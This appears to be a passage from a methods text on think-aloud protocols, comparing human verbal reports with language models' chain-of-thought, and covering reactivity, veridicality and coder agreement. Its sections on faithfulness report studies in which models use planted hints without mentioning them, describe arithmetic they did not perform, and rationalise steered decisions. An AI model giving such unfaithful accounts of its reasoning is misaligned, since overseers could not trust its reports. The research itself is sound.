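Psychologists who study memory for faces have found larger losses. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who had described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it later than people who had not. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing and proposed that describing a face draws attention to what is easy to put into words, such as hair colour, at the expense of what is not. The effect did not occur with material that is already verbal, such as a spoken statement.

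Researchers have reported similar losses on insight problems, where the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly. One example is joining nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which requires lines that run outside the square. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argued in 1993 that language can interfere with insight, but found no such effect on logical problems.

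Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, replied that participants in the verbal overshadowing experiments were not thinking aloud. The experimenters told them to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible for a full five minutes. He thought this prescribed description caused the loss, and that people who freely voice whatever comes to mind would not suffer it. He and Simon had made a similar objection to experiments in which people had to give reasons, such as why they preferred one painting to another.

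The reply is convincing for faces, because listing someone's features for five minutes is very different from simply thinking aloud. It also shows that the meta-analysis does not justify a rule that explaining always helps. Asking people for descriptions or reasons improved their performance on average, but can worsen it when the task depends on something hard to put into words.

The reply does not cover losses that occur under correct instructions. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, followed Ericsson and Simon's guidelines for think-aloud instructions. They gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. The graphs stayed in view, so memory should not have been a problem, and their content was easy to put into words.

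Ali and Peebles compared four groups of 15 students. One group studied each graph silently and then said what it showed, and another thought aloud. A third thought aloud and then gave a summary, to check whether having to tell someone the result had helped the silent group. A fourth thought aloud alone in the room, to check whether the experimenter's presence had hurt performance. When all 60 students were ranked from the fewest graphs understood to the most, the silent group had an average rank of 40.8, and the other three groups had averages between 24.6 and 29.6.

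Groups of 15 are too small to "definitively demonstrate" reactivity, as Ali and Peebles say their results do. But they ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations, and their experiment is a fair counterexample to the claim that correct instructions are enough to keep thinking aloud from changing performance. A test developer who wants to know whether thinking aloud changes performance on a particular set of items still has to give those items to a silent group.

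### Chain-of-thought prompting on tasks where thinking hurts people

Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often improves scores, especially in mathematics. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for exceptions using six tasks from the psychological literature on which talking or deliberating makes people do worse. They adapted the tasks for language models and compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning.

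The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that they tested on all six tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o answering directly | GPT-4o with chain of thought | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct | Six of seven did worse |
| Face recognition | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct | All five did worse, one not significantly |
| Categories with exceptions | 2.9 passes to learn a list | 12.5 passes | Both needed more than twice as many |
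| Logical inconsistency (one of three sets of items) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct | Two did better and two worse |
| Tilting cups of water | 38% correct | 40% correct | No significant change |
| Choosing a flat (best one clearly ahead) | 80% correct | 87% correct | Two did better; one often gave no answer |

In the artificial grammar task, the model was given 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments those who tried to put the rules into words did worse. In the face task, the model had to find the same person among five pictures that all fitted one verbal description, so any description it wrote was of little use.

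The third task shows most clearly how written reasoning can do harm. The model had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the category for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had the whole list right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using that one feature alone. People who have to explain the categories also tend to look for a general rule and learn more slowly. The disadvantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, so the cause was the strategy that the written reasoning led to rather than the writing itself.

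Liu and colleagues attribute the different results on the other three tasks to differences between people and models:

- Logical inconsistency: people were worse at noticing that two statements contradicted each other if they first had to explain how both could be true. The experimenters had chosen people without training in logic, whereas the models had seen a great deal of logic in their training text and could use it when they reasoned in writing.
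- Tilting cups: people judge better at what angle water will reach the rim if they imagine tilting the cup than if they reason in words. The models probably had no such motor imagery to lose.
- Choosing a flat: people saw 48 statements about four flats for four seconds each, and chose worse after deliberating than after a distracting task. The models had all the statements in front of them and could add up the advantages and disadvantages.

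These explanations are plausible, and Liu and colleagues had some of them in mind before they ran the tests. But they had to change the tasks for the models, and they acknowledge that the changes may have removed the effect. A model working from a limited memory of the flats might also choose worse after deliberating.

Choosing tasks from psychology helped Liu and colleagues find failures. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from a separate collection of 378 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought, and none showed an average loss as large as the one on their chosen tasks. In models, as in people, asking for reasoning can improve answers on average across many tasks but make them substantially worse on some. The models they tested date from 2024, so the sizes of these losses may not hold for current ones.

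### Why a model has no silent control group

The largest drop in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report was for o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before every answer. It got 57.7 per cent of 440 artificial grammar problems right, compared with 94.0 per cent for GPT-4o answering directly. They compared two models because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so some of the gap could come from other differences between the models. But GPT-4o itself got only 62.5 per cent when it reasoned in writing, apparently on the same problems.

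Even a comparison within one model differs from a test of reactivity in people. A student working silently on the algebra item still multiplies out the bracket and collects the terms. Thinking aloud adds speech to these steps, and the experiment tests whether the speech disturbs them.

A language model, by contrast, computes each new piece of text from all the text before it. Once it has written "2x = 14", it can use that line in the next step. Without the written steps, the model has to reach the answer with much less computation and no intermediate results to read. Telling it to answer directly is therefore more like making the student answer at once, without working the problem out even mentally. Removing the reasoning in effect changes the test-taker, so there is no silent version of the same process to use as a control.

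Comparing scores with and without a chain of thought still shows how much the written reasoning helps or harms the result. But a gain from 53 to 94 per cent on a logic task does not show that the chain of thought distorted a process the model would otherwise have carried out without writing it down. Equal scores would also not show that the model had used the same method both times.

A closer parallel to the human experiment is to let the model reason in both conditions and vary only how much it writes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) did this with 25 models, many of them trained to reason before answering. Each model answered the same mathematics problems many times. Wang and Reid then paired shorter solutions with ones at least one and a half times as long that followed the same plan, as judged by another language model. For 13 reasoning models from various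 developers, the longer solutions were right 0.5 percentage points less often on a set of harder problems, practically no difference. For a group of models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the longer solutions were right 1.9 points more often.

Their method also helps explain reports that reasoning models "overthink", meaning their longer solutions are more often wrong. In one small model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 before Wang and Reid matched the plans and almost zero afterwards. Models write more when an attempt is going badly, so a long solution can be a sign of difficulty rather than its cause. This may not explain every case, since Wang and Reid also cite 2025 work by Ghosal and colleagues in which extra thinking first improved the answers and then made them worse.

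In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote solutions in short and long versions and had four models finish them. They hid the numbers so that the models could not copy the answer. The longer versions usually helped, typically by one to four percentage points. Filler of the same length did not help, which suggests that the content matters and not only the extra computation. Longer solutions also did better in the first experiment, where the additional text tended to check the work. Restating a step made no difference. None of these comparisons includes a model answering without any reasoning, so they do not show whether newer models still lose accuracy by reasoning about artificial grammars or faces.

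## Where verbal reports misdescribe the process, in people and in models

A student's report of how she solved an item can be wrong even when thinking aloud didn't change how she solved it. Veridicality is how far a report matches the process it describes. A report can fail by omission, when it leaves out something that affected the answer, or by fabrication, when it describes something that did not happen. Suppose a student solves 3(x − 2) = x + 8 by trying the answer options. If she says only "seven", her report omits the method. If she says afterwards that she multiplied out the bracket, she has fabricated a method, though she may sincerely believe she used it. Veridicality is separate from reactivity, which is when having to talk changes how she works. If talking makes her switch methods and she describes the new one accurately, her report is still veridical.

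The accuracy of a verbal report (veridicality) is harder to test than its effect on the process (reactivity), because the report is often the only record of that process. A test needs independent evidence of the same process, such as a solution time too short for the method the person describes. Researchers can also introduce something that influences people's answers and see whether they mention it.

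### Causes that people do not mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, relied mainly on experiments in which they planted a cause of people's behaviour. In one, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by, as if for a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people looked along the row from left to right and put off choosing, as shoppers often do.

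Any reason that cited a difference in quality must have been mistaken, since there was none. Individual denials are harder to judge. About a quarter of the people would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so some of the denials may have been true.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is closer to a test item. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Maier immediately asked how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving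 cord.

Those who did mention the hint may not have been remembering its effect. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord helped no one. When he gave people this hint before the useful one, all of them said that the twirling had helped and the useful hint had not.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of the process. In a more direct test of this idea, they had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the extract's impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost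 the same effect. The readers could therefore have given their explanation without any special knowledge of their own reactions.

Under this theory, people give correct explanations when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A correct explanation therefore does not prove that the person observed the cause at work.

The experiments cannot show how often ordinary reports are wrong, since Nisbett and Wilson admit they chose situations largely because they expected people to misjudge them. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better, though. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their studies used unsuitable statistical tests.

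### What the reply defends

Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the inaccurate reports came from asking people for information they had never attended to. The shoppers may never have thought about position, so when the interviewer asked for reasons, they had to infer some.

This is a good defence of thinking aloud against the charge of fabrication, since think-aloud instructions don't ask for reasons. A shopper who said, while choosing, that the last pair felt softer would have been reporting a real thought, but the transcript would have omitted the effect of the pair's position on the choice. Similarly, a protocol can show that a student tried the answer options in the equation, but it may not show that the page layout prompted her to do so.

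Silence in a transcript is also hard to interpret. If a strong student says nothing between reading an item and answering it, she may have used a well-practised routine, recognised the item or guessed.

### Children who took a shortcut before they reported it

*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) uses solution time as evidence of children's strategies that is independent of their verbal reports. It describes an experiment that Siegler and Stern published in 1998, using problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the answer must be the first number.

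Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. These children then had seven more weekly sessions. In four of them, one group received only problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other received an equal mixture of these and problems such as 18 + 5 − 7. After every problem, the researchers asked the child how they had solved it, then classified the method using the reply, the solution time and a video recording. The table shows the three main classifications.

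| Solution time | Visible calculation | What the child said | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Yes | Added and subtracted | Computation |
| 4 seconds or less | No | Did not add or subtract | Reported shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less | No | Added and subtracted | Unreported shortcut |

Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Solution times fell abruptly, averaging 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unreported use and less than 3 seconds on the problem where it occurred. On those faster problems, the children did not mention the shortcut and instead described a calculation that the times make very unlikely.

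Children used the shortcut without reporting it on only 9 per cent of trials in the whole experiment. In the group that received only shortcut problems, however, they did so on 80 per cent of the three trials just before they first reported it. A researcher studying how children acquire a method would thus get the least accurate reports just when the children were acquiring it.

Siegler and Stern took these results as evidence that the children were at first unaware of the shortcut. *Unconscious Insights*, a shorter account of the experiment, argues that lack of vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because 80 per cent of the children in the group that received only shortcut problems reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. Siegler and Araya later built a computer simulation in which a strategy becomes reportable only after enough use, and slower strategies become reportable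 sooner. A new strategy that takes two or three seconds would therefore go unreported at first.

But a child might also notice the shortcut and say she had calculated, because teachers usually want calculation, then admit to the shortcut a few problems later, once nobody had objected. The times do not rule this out, so the experiment is better evidence that the reports were false than that the children were unaware of using the shortcut.

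### How instructions shape what people report

Adults' reports of simple arithmetic raise the same problem. In 1996, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz asked adults after each sum how they had solved it, and 81 per cent reported at least two methods, such as remembering and counting. For sums above 10, excluding doubles such as 7 + 7, people reported methods other than remembering about 46 per cent of the time. Psychologists had long believed that adults just remember the answers to sums such as 8 + 5.

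Kirk and Ashcraft suspected that the instructions had encouraged these reports. In their 2001 experiments, they gave some adults instructions that favoured remembering and gave others instructions that favoured different methods, and the reports shifted accordingly. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* points out that such shifts make it risky to compare proportions across studies.

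Kirk and Ashcraft raised three related concerns about verbal reports, listed by Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007) in *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic*. People may be unable to report automatic steps accurately (veridicality), having to report may change how they solve the sums (reactivity), and instructions may reveal the hypothesis and lead people to confirm it (demand). A shift in reports does not show which of these caused it. Someone who has just read about counting might count more often, or might only report counting more often.

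Thevenot and colleagues avoided relying on reports by testing people's memory for the numbers in a problem. Someone calculating 37 + 28 has to split the numbers into parts such as 30 and 7, which weakens memory for the originals. Deciding whether 31 lies between 37 and 28 requires no splitting. People who recognise the original numbers less well after adding than after comparing probably calculated the answer, while people who recognise them equally well after both tasks probably remembered it.

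Fifty-seven students did both tasks with the same pairs of numbers. The table shows how often they recognised the second number of a pair.

| Numbers | After adding | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 80% | 97% |
| One digit, sum of 12 or more | 86% | 97% |
| One digit, sum of 10 or less | 91% | 93% |

Adding had a significant effect for the first two kinds of pairs but not for the third, which agrees with what LeFevre and colleagues' participants had reported. In a second experiment, students who were good at arithmetic appeared to remember the answers to the larger one-digit sums as well.

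Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, found two problems with the recognition method that make this agreement weaker support for the reports than it first appeared. Switching from arithmetic to a memory task contaminated the results, and the method failed to detect the effect of at least one factor known to influence people's choice of strategy. Researchers therefore need to validate an independent trace too before they use it to judge a report.

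### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can run a cleaner version of the planted-cause experiment on a language model, because they can give the same model the same item with and without the cause. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, one on many academic subjects and one on graduate-level science, then repeated each question with a hint that pointed to one of the options.

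Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another placed the answer in data attached to the question. For cases where the model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

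Researchers who study language models call this property faithfulness, which corresponds closely to veridicality. The missing acknowledgements are omissions. Lack of space does not explain them, because the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average. It is less clear whether the rest of the text was fabricated. A hint may lead a model to write a false justification, or to look harder for real arguments for the hinted option. The percentages come from models released in early 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

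### A model's account of its own addition

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

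Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but developed its own way of adding during training. Its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants because it describes how such sums are usually done. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation using a simplified substitute for the network and captured only part of it, but the process they found is very different from carrying the 1.

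This was a retrospective report, because the model gave the answer before explaining it. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used those lines to reach the answer, and the same description might have been accurate.

### Decisions that precede the written reasoning

A model may already favour one decision when it starts writing its chain of thought. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the decision from the model's internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks, the classifier scored above 0.9 for both models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

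This result alone does not show that the models had already decided. The request often makes it clear whether a tool fits, so the classifier might have detected only that the model understood the request. In up to a fifth of cases, the classifier's early prediction also differed from its prediction at the end of the reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity as well, pushing it towards or away from a tool call. Their strongest push reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push of similar strength in an unrelated direction reversed none.

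In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unaltered model reasoned that it could not play music. The altered model noted the same problem but then reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the original and altered responses. Based on those comparisons, the researchers report that the written reasoning often rationalised a reversed decision instead of resisting it.

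The experiment shows that something other than the stated reasons can drive both the decision and the text. It is weaker evidence that the decision came before the text, because the researchers kept pushing the model while it wrote. The text also seems to have contributed to the reversals. For one model, the strongest push towards a tool call reversed 62 per cent of decisions when the model reasoned in writing, but only 29 per cent when it did not.

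### When a model needs the written steps

Chen and colleagues' hints were easy enough for the models to use without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was too complicated to use without written working, the model nearly always showed that working in its chain of thought. Wang and Reid's experiments with rewritten solutions also suggest that models use what they write.

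The pattern resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of people, who can report intermediate results but not automatic steps. If a model has to write down "2x = 14" to continue, that step will appear in its text. But the text can omit simple influences even on a difficult problem. A model might need several lines of algebra to reach its answer and also be swayed by a professor's opinion that it never mentions.

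### Which checks carry over

The main causes of misreporting in people have rough counterparts in models.

| Cause of the error | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that leave no record | Automatic steps never enter short-term memory | The network computes results that it doesn't write down |
| Borrowed explanations | People infer what would plausibly cause their behaviour | Models reproduce ways of explaining learned from text |
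| Pressure to give a certain kind of report | People try to please the interviewer or follow cues in the instructions | Training can reward answers, or reasoning that looks good, whether or not the account is accurate |

In practice, people and models differ most in the third row. An interviewer can reduce the pressure on a student by giving neutral instructions, but training has shaped a model before anyone questions it. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not necessarily make its reports complete. Chen and colleagues found that such training at first made a model acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on the other.

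Researchers can check reports from both people and models by planting a cause that influences the answer and seeing whether the report mentions it. This works better for models because they can answer the same item afresh with and without the planted cause, while a person who has already answered an item cannot. Comparing reports with an outsider's explanations should also work for models. If a second model that sees only the question and the answer writes the same explanation as the first, that explanation is little evidence of how the first model reached its answer.

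The recognition test of Thevenot and colleagues does not work on language models, because a model still has the original numbers in its input after adding them. Solution times as Siegler and Stern used them do not work either, because the time a model takes depends heavily on how much it writes. However, researchers can delete or change a line in a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes, while they cannot remove "2x = 14" from a student's memory to see whether she still gets 7.

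## Turning transcripts into codes, and how reliable the codes are

To find out how common a method is, researchers cut each transcript into segments, give each segment a code (a label such as "calculates"), and count the codes. Two people can segment and code the same transcript differently, so even when the verbal reports are accurate, the results depend partly on the coding.

### From recording to segments

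Suppose a student thinks aloud while solving the algebra item from the first section, 3(x − 2) = x + 8, with the options 1, 3.5, 5 and 7. In this invented transcript, she says:

> Okay, three times x minus two equals x plus eight. So three x minus six. Um, I could just try them. Five. Three times three is nine, and five plus eight is thirteen, so no. Seven. Three times five is fifteen, and seven plus eight is fifteen. So it's D.

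Even transcription involves decisions. "Three times x minus two" could mean 3(x − 2) or 3x − 2, and a student who misread the equation as the second would get 5, one of the wrong options. The transcriber should write down the words and leave the brackets to the coders. The transcriber should also record hesitations, since the "um" comes just as the student changes her method. Speech-recognition software makes mistakes too, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to remove transcripts in which it had turned silence into phrases such as "Thank you".

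The researcher then chooses the size of the segments. Cutting by clause gives nine segments, and cutting by idea gives six, because everything the student says about trying 5 becomes one segment, as does everything about trying 7. Cutting by episode, a stretch of work with a single purpose, gives two, because she starts on the equation and then tries the options.

| Segment size | "Calculates" | "Eliminates options" | Reading, planning, answering | Total |
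|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Idea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Episode | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Eliminating options is five times as common as calculating if the researcher counts clauses, but the two are equally common if she counts episodes. Counting episodes is enough to show which methods a student used, while counting ideas shows how many options the student tried. Clause counts depend heavily on how much a student talks. Computer-based tasks also allow transcripts to be divided by logged actions. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) treats everything a student says between two logged actions, such as hint requests, as one segment.

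A textbook chapter, *Segmenting the Data*, recommends segmenting all the transcripts before coding any of them, so that the analyst makes one kind of decision at a time. Doing both at once takes less work. Lim, Bannert and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols*, had two assistants segment and code recordings of 29 students in one step. They coded 17,477 activities, about one every four and a half seconds.

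If two coders cut a transcript differently, they have no common set of segments on which to compare codes. Comparing only the segments that happen to match would leave out the awkward passages. Agreement on boundaries therefore needs its own check, and a simple percentage is misleading. The transcript above has 50 words and 49 gaps where a coder could cut. A coder who cuts by clause and one who cuts by idea agree on 46 of those gaps, or 94 per cent, mostly because neither would cut in the middle of a phrase. They share only five of the eight boundaries that at least one of them marks.

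### Where the codes come from

A researcher can start a coding scheme from a task analysis, listing the possible routes to the answer and what a student taking each route would probably say before reading any transcripts. For this item, "calculates" could cover multiplying out the bracket and collecting terms, and "eliminates options" could cover trying the options in the equation. The codebook should define each code and give examples, including near misses. "Three times three is nine" is a calculation, but the student's purpose is to test an option. Unless the codebook tells coders to code by purpose, one careful coder will choose "calculates" and another "eliminates options".

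Fixing the coding scheme in advance makes for a fairer test of the researcher's account of the process, because she has committed to what would count as support. But a fixed scheme cannot code thoughts she did not foresee. The scheme Wurgaft and colleagues used for the Game of 24 could not represent the remark "There has to be some multiplication here."

The alternative is to read a sample of transcripts, group similar remarks and name the groups. This might show that many students start rearranging the equation and give up. But the researcher has fitted the scheme to those transcripts, so she needs new ones to test whether the pattern is general.

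Many researchers combine the two approaches. Hammer and Berland, in *Confusing claims for data*, describe a 2009 study in which Berland and Reiser began with categories from the literature, including evidence and inference. They could not reliably tell the two apart in students' writing, so they coded whether the student had kept them distinct. This difficulty led to one of the study's findings, that texts that kept evidence and inference distinct were more likely to contain persuasive statements.

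### Training and blinding the coders

Coders usually practise on a few transcripts, compare their codes and revise the codebook where they differ. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study of educational dialogue, two research assistants needed long discussions to tell genuine confusion from frustrated requests for the answer. After training, two coders independently code all the transcripts or the same sample of them. This is called double coding.

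Coders should not know whether the student's answer was right. Suppose a student says "three x minus six", goes quiet and chooses D. A coder who knows that D is right may assume that the student finished the algebra silently, but might have coded the same words as a guess if the answer had been wrong. The study would then find that successful students calculate more, partly because the coders assumed they did. Students often say their answer aloud, so the researcher may also have to remove the end of the transcript. Wurgaft and colleagues showed their coders the submitted answer, which weakens their comparisons between successful and unsuccessful attempts.

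### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders label 100 segments, using only two codes:

| | Coder B: "calculates" | Coder B: "eliminates options" |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: "calculates" | 60 | 10 |
| Coder A: "eliminates options" | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 segments, so observed agreement is .80. However, each of them uses "calculates" 70 times and "eliminates options" 30 times. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would both have chosen "calculates" for .70 × .70 = .49 of the segments and "eliminates options" for .30 × .30 = .09. Chance agreement is therefore .58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

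kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (.80 − .58) / (1 − .58) ≈ .52

Both coders would report 70 calculations and 30 eliminations, so comparing only their totals would hide all 20 disagreements. By a common convention, kappa above .60 is "substantial" agreement and kappa above .80 is "almost perfect", though these cutoffs are arbitrary.

When a code is rare, a few disagreements can change kappa a lot. Suppose the coders also mark whether a student checks her answer. They both mark one segment, each marks three that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 93. They agree on 94 per cent of segments, but chance agreement is .923, so kappa is only .22. The low figure is fair, since they agree on just one of the seven segments that either marked. But it is also unstable, because kappa would have been .48 if one coder had labelled two segments differently,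 adding one of the other's marks and dropping one of her own unmatched marks.

*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same numbers. For a theme called "covariance", a language model's codes had 93 per cent agreement but a kappa of .20. Adding self-consistency, which combines several answers from the model, raised agreement slightly, to 97 per cent, and kappa much more, to .49.

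A single very common code has a similar effect. In *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students who used language models for mathematics, two coders agreed on 87 per cent of cases for one set of codes and 85 per cent for another, with kappas of .81 and .70. In the second set, 66 per cent of the students' submissions fell under one code. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about .32 for the first set and .50 for the second.

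Reporting kappa for each code is therefore better than reporting one figure for the whole scheme. The two assistants in *From Tool to Teammate* had kappas of .78, .73 and .70 on three separate questions about each student message, but .89 when the researchers combined all three. The combined figure is probably higher because labels for different questions cannot be confused with each other, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

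### Disagreements, and codes that are reliably wrong

When two coders disagree, they usually discuss the segment until they settle on a code, or a third person decides. Researchers should calculate kappa before this happens, because resolving disagreements can raise it substantially. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, kappa between the author and one coder rose after one person ruled on the disagreements, from .33 to .83 for whether the model empathised and from .26 to .80 for whether it warned the user. The study acknowledges that agreement after such rulings largely measures how consistent one person is.

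When one coder is a person and the other is a language model, whoever settles their disagreements may favour one of them. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of tutoring transcripts, hid which coder was which by randomly labelling them "Rater 1" and "Rater 2".

Some disagreement remains after training. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three people coded messages that could each have several codes. After three rounds of practice and discussion, their agreement was .52, measured as the codes they shared divided by all the codes any of them used. The paper treats this as normal for complex material, but that much disagreement makes their consensus doubtful as ground truth.

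Coders can also agree on a code that is wrong. Hammer and Berland give the example of asking people to code an oval as a circle or a square. They would all choose "circle" and be wrong. In the transcript above, both coders might label "three x minus six" as calculating and conclude that the student solved the item partly by algebra, although she abandoned that step. Berland describes one of her projects in which coders agreed 75 to 85 per cent of the time and the codes showed an interesting pattern, but she could not see that pattern in the videos and transcripts.

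Hammer and Berland argue that codes are claims about data and that researchers should stop presenting them as the data. They want articles to show borderline cases and to take coders' disagreements into account in the results. This seems right, because if coders disagree on a fifth of the segments, a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of students may come from the coding.

### Language models as coders

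Wurgaft and colleagues had 4,947 usable trials to code from their Game of 24 experiment, from 541 of the 640 people assigned to think aloud. They used a language model to turn each transcript into a search graph, where each point is the set of numbers the player still has and each link is an operation. For example, a player with 4, 7, 8 and 8 who says "eight over eight is one" moves to 4, 7 and 1.

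Kappa does not suit graphs, so the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's, relative to the size of the graphs. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand. All seven models tested agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges of agreement overlapped substantially for the best three models. The humans took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 trials. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the researchers chose, coded it in under two hours for $74.

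These savings let researchers study far more people. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses an even larger set of 44,038 transcripts of people making risky decisions. The lower agreement probably matters little for broad patterns, such as the finding that players of the Game of 24 use addition most and division least, but it matters more for rare events. Players set a subgoal, such as trying to make 12 first, in only 9 per cent of trials. They solved 65 per cent of trials with one subgoal and 53 per cent with none, but this pattern was weaker or not significant when either of two other models did the coding. Those models made more errors, so Claude's codes may be closer to the truth, but researchers should still check such a finding by hand.

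In studies of classroom talk and group problem solving, models also tend to agree with people slightly less than people agree with each other. *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026) reports kappas of .72 to .85 between people coding collaborative problem solving, and .69 to .75 between GPT-4o and people. For students' explanations in classroom interviews, *What do you say?* (2025) reports .82 between people and .78 between GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o fell short of the required .70 on four other codes, including one for questions that asked students to describe their thinking, so a person applied those codes instead.

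In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning*, Ren, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 600 think-aloud remarks by undergraduates. The models were more accurate for mathematics than for biology. They recognised mathematical problem solving fairly consistently, but how well they recognised students' judgements of their own learning depended much more on the task. Adding examples to the instructions made the models significantly worse at recognising subgoals, so a prompt that helps with one code can hurt another.

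Most of these models date from 2024. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that sufficiently capable models now agree with human coders about as well as the humans agree with each other. That can be a low standard. On one set of texts, average agreement on a measure similar to kappa was only .51 among the study's own human coders and .45 among the original ones.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may misread a remark in the same way. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' written answers with a median kappa of .88. The study rightly describes this as evidence of reliability, not validity against human judgement.

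A model may code reliably with one codebook but not with another. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), GPT-5 coded students' messages to an AI system with substantial to almost perfect agreement with human coders. With a second codebook, about the similarity of pieces of program code, agreement was too low to be useful. Even with the first codebook, one of the human coders reviewed all the transcripts and corrected the model's labels.

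## Cognitive laboratories in test development, and how often such evidence is reported

Test developers run cognitive laboratories mainly to find faulty items early enough to rewrite them. Students may misread an item, for example, or get it right without the skill it is supposed to measure. A developer can find such faults without coding every clause of a transcript.

### Between item writing and field testing

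After writers draft an item, specialists check its content and look for anything that might disadvantage some students. Later, a large sample of students tries the item in a pilot or field test. That trial shows how many students get the item right, but not why the others get it wrong. Test developers usually run a cognitive laboratory before the trial, while the item is still easy to change.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP Pretesting of Survey and Cognitive Items for Pilot* (2015) contains plans to try out new mathematics and reading items before pilot tests in 2017 and 2018.

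| Activity | What students do | Most students planned | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
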